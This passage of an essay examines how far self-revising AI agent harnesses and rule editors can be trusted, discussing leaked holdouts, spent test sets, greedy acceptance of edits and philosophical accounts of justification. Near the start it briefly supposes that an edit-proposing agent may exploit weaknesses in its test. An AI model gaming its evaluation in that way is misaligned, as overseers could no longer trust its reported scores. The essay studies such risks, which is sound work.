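Published theorems cover the separate statistical tools, but Sengupta only conjectures that the limit still holds when SEA combines them. The agent that proposes edits has learned from earlier results and may find weaknesses in the test. The correction also needs a number for how strongly edits change the situations the agent faces. SEA takes this number as a setting because there is no way to estimate it during a run with a guarantee on the estimate.

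Sengupta ran SEA on 52 software-repair tasks, but the experiments don't test the budget because the part that accepts or rejects harness edits was off in all these runs. It was off because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other scheduled algorithms combined. With GPT-5.5 as the base model, SEA solved 34 tasks with its main algorithms on and 29 with them off. With GLM 5.2, it solved 28 and 24, respectively.

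When Sengupta ran that part alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the same configuration as in the control run. It solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in the control run. Luck alone can therefore change the result by about seven tasks, more than the gain of four or five from the whole system. An auditor could use a ledger of SEA's certificates to check whether the system followed its rules, but not whether those rules keep the risk within the budget.

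### Many checks on the same evidence

Christopher Meiklejohn's project to recognise songs in live recordings by the band Goose shows how a series of checks can rest on one mistake. Meiklejohn (2026) explains in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* that each row of his data contained a pair of performances, and no pair was in both the training and the held-out data. But a single performance could be in both, paired with one recording for training and another for testing. The held-out rows therefore contained music that the model had been trained on.

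The project had calculated further files from this split. One integrity check compared a value in the project's list of expected results with a value recalculated from saved data. The two matched because both came from the same contaminated computation, so the match did not independently confirm the result. The check could detect a copying error, but not any distortion caused by the original split.

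Meiklejohn's project eventually removed 1,120 derived files, but some of these came from a second failure, in which a rule based on ninety-second segments had counted several minutes of composed music as improvisation. The surviving records don't assign every file to one failure or the other, so the total doesn't show how many came from the leak. The case is one developer's account of his own project, and he gives no figure for how much the leak inflated the accuracy. It is still a clear example of how an early fault can spread through later steps that have no faults of their own, since a program can correctly calculate a feature from the wrong data.

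Agreement between AI agents can have the same weakness. In *Forage V2*, Xie (2026) had agents collect data on NVIDIA's desktop graphics cards without telling them how many there were. Agents using a stronger model worked through the task six times and left 54 notes for later runs. Six runs with a weaker model then started from these notes, and three of them estimated the total at exactly 266. Xie suggests that the notes had calibrated the agents' judgement. But all three had read the same notes, so they might have agreed on 266 even if the notes were wrong. It would have been much stronger evidence if three runs had reached 266 without the notes.

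### When a holdout is spent

Meiklejohn concludes from his project that once a holdout result has influenced a system's development, the holdout can no longer confirm the same claim about that system or any version descended from it. Starting a new branch of the code, deleting the result, or asking another AI agent to rerun the test doesn't help, because the result has already influenced the choices that people or agents made after seeing it.

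If the retailer's editor adds rules about furniture assembly after seeing where version 40 failed on 2,000 new questions, those questions can no longer provide independent confirmation of version 41 or any later version. They can still do so for an old version that nobody has changed since, because the results did not influence it.

The questions also remain usable for unrelated purposes. The company could use them to test a program that sends messages to the right department, provided that nobody chose its design, thresholds or test rules based on version 40's results. Meiklejohn recommends treating doubtful cases as already opened. Tracing contamination through people's decisions is stricter than treating it as a property of a file, but it wastes less data, since a recording that someone used to debug one system isn't off limits for everything else.

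### What the editor never tried

An early mistake can limit the final result even if the editor tests every step on new questions. Suppose that in round 2 the editor compares two ways of organising the rules, by product and by topic. Both versions have a true accuracy of 70%, but the product layout scores higher by luck, so the editor keeps it and writes all later edits for it. Over the next 38 rounds, every accepted edit is a real improvement, and accuracy rises to 80%. With the topic layout, accuracy would have reached 88% for the same effort.

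None of the later tests could reveal this, because they only compare product-based versions with each other, and nobody built the alternatives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't compare how the search proceeds after a decision with how it would have proceeded after a different one.

Some loops reduce the problem by keeping several lines of development. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts methods that search close to the incumbent with methods that keep an archive of different lineages. An editor with such an archive could return to the topic layout in round 20. False acceptances can still occur, because the loop uses measured scores to decide what to keep.

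### Does the history matter at all?

Another response to the carry-over argument is that it is unnecessary. In 2015, Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defended time-slice rationality, the view that what someone should believe now depends only on their present state of mind, including what they seem to remember. One of Hedden's reasons comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine turned one person into two copies, we could work out what each copy should believe without deciding which one was the original person.

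For the retailer, this means checking rule 212 against the company's current terms instead of asking whether the rule was a good idea in March. When the terms settle the question, this check is the best thing the editor can do, and the 40 rounds make little difference.

Scores are harder to judge in this way. A score of 82% on 200 questions is good evidence about a version if its author never saw the questions, but much weaker evidence if the author read them after every round. Hedden and Moss can reply that the log of those rounds is part of today's evidence. But suppose someone deletes the log and a new editor takes over. The new editor may reasonably take the 82% at face value, even though deleting the log did not improve the knowledge base. Their view is a fair way to assess the editor's judgment, but it doesn't assess the rules themselves, as the retailer wanted.

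Critics also point out that when evidence permits two opinions, someone who switched between them every hour would be rational at every moment. Hedden avoids this result by holding that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief, which many philosophers find too strict.

### Keeping rules without their reasons

Conservatives in the theory of knowledge hold that already having a belief gives someone some reason to keep it. Harman's view about forgotten reasons is a version of this position. It has a practical advantage, because an editor who reopened all 300 rules every morning would get little done.

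The difficulty is that conservatism gives a belief credit merely because the editor already holds it. If a coin toss decided which of two equally good rules the editor adopted, conservatism would favour the winner from then on. It can also make the editor count evidence twice. If an email makes Sunday delivery 60% likely and the editor writes the rule, the rule's existence then seems to make Sunday delivery a little more likely. Conservatism is easier to defend as a policy for saving effort, under which the editor leaves a rule alone until there is some reason to check it.

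Preservationism, a more modest view, holds that memory can carry a belief's original justification forward without adding to it, as Tyler Burge argued in 1993. On this view, a retailer's rule that came from the company's terms would stay justified after everyone had forgotten the source, and a rule that never had good support wouldn't gain any with age. This avoids the double counting, but it doesn't help an editor tell which untraced rules had good support. The justification also survives only if the content does, so the note on wholesale prices lost its support when someone shortened it to "prices exclude tax".

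### Trusting the procedure

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, one that mostly produces true beliefs. When the process is reasoning from other beliefs, those beliefs must be justified too, and the reasoning must mostly lead from truths to truths. This closely resembles the carry-over argument and has the same problem with accumulated risk. If a conclusion depends on 40 steps and each has a 98% chance of preserving the truth, the chance that they all do is 45%.

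Few rules depend on 40 steps, however. The mattress rule depends on a clause in the terms and the editor's reading of it. If each is 98% likely to be right, the rule is about 96% likely to be right, regardless of how many other edits the log contains. For a single rule, the number of steps that support it matters more than the length of the history, and a provenance record would show that number.

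Researchers can measure the reliability of a revision loop directly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, an average of 45.6% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept brought no improvement, but the figure ranged from 35% to 65% across the six settings. Such variation illustrates a difficulty for Goldman's view that Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised in 1998. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, each with its own degree of reliability. The editor's procedure could be described as "greedy acceptance", "greedy acceptance with 200 questions" or "greedy acceptance for edits about delivery", and Goldman's theory doesn't specify which description to use.

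A procedure can also be unreliable at each step and still produce a good final version. Greedy acceptance raised test scores by an average of 23.6 points in those experiments, compared with 24.8 for TRUST and 22.4 for PACE. The variant of Wu and colleagues' method that accepted no revisions made no false acceptances, but it didn't raise scores either. The retailer therefore has to choose between a procedure that rarely adds a bad rule and one that usually ends with a good knowledge base.

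### Judging the series by its predictions

Imre Lakatos judged the whole series of theories rather than a single step or the final theory. A research programme in his sense has a hard core of ideas that its members don't give up, and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if its changes keep leading to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its changes only explain facts that were already known.

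Lakatos didn't require every step to be sound. Niels Bohr built his 1913 model of the atom partly on a theory of electricity and magnetism that it contradicted. But he predicted that certain spectral lines others had attributed to hydrogen came from helium, and experiments soon confirmed this. Lakatos counted the programme as progressive despite its inconsistent foundations.

The retailer could apply this standard by scoring the current version on each month's new questions before the editor reads them. The editor can then use those questions to prepare the next version. Meiklejohn plans to collect evidence from future concerts in a similar way. Suppose the score on the old 200 questions rises from 82% to 91% over six months. If the scores on the new questions stay at 77%, the series is degenerating, because the edits only help with questions the editor has already read. If they rise to 84%,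 the edits are probably helping other customers too, provided the new questions haven't become easier.

Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard has no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, so a scientist can always ask for another year. Lakatos accepted that it can be rational to continue with a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters admit its poor record. He saw the standard as a way to judge a programme's record, without a rule for when to stop. A retailer that has to choose a version by Friday needs a further rule, such as going back to the last version with a clear gain on new questions.

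Good predictions can't show that every rule in a series is true, either. The false tax and discount rules together would have predicted every new total correctly until the tax rate changed.

### Testing the result, the parts and the path

An editor with doubts about version 40 can test it as a whole on new questions, remove one rule at a time, or repeat the revision process with the cases in a different order. Each answers a different question:

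| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh test of the final version | How well the version does on new cases from the same source | Which rules are true, and whether the editor had good reason to add them |
| Removal of one rule | Whether the rule affects the score, given all the others | Whether the rule is true, and whether another rule makes up for it |
| Replay in another order | Whether the rule or the final score depended on the order of the cases | Whether all the replays share the same mistake |

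Removal works best for rules that affect many questions. A rule that matters to 1 customer in 1,000 changes about two of 2,000 answers, which is hard to tell from noise. Removing only the false discount rule makes the score worse, so the editor would conclude that the rule was valuable.

A rule that appears in nine of ten replays probably doesn't depend on the order. But if all ten replays use the same faulty reference answer, they may all produce the same false rule. Replay is also nearly impossible with a human editor, who will remember the first run.

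The fresh test is the most useful of the three for someone who only wants to know whether the version works. Suppose version 1 gets 70% of 2,000 new questions right and version 40 gets 85%. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so the revisions have improved the answers as the judge measures them. The result would be the same if 20 of the edits had produced the whole gain and the rest had done nothing.

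Wu and colleagues could calculate the true quality of every version in 2,000 simulated runs. In each run, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a method for estimating areas under curves and accepted any change that did better on eight sampled problems. In 76.5% of the runs, it accepted at least one change that made the method worse. Yet the average share of problems solved rose from 47.2% to 75.8%. With a strict limit on errors, the runs reached 77.7% but required about nine times as many evaluations. Most of the final versions would rightly have passed a fresh test, although most of the histories contained a change that the program should have rejected.

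A company that only wants to put version 40 into service may therefore need just the fresh test. An editor about to write version 41 needs to know more, because the next edit will rely on particular rules. If that edit relies on the discount rule, it could go wrong despite version 40's 85%.
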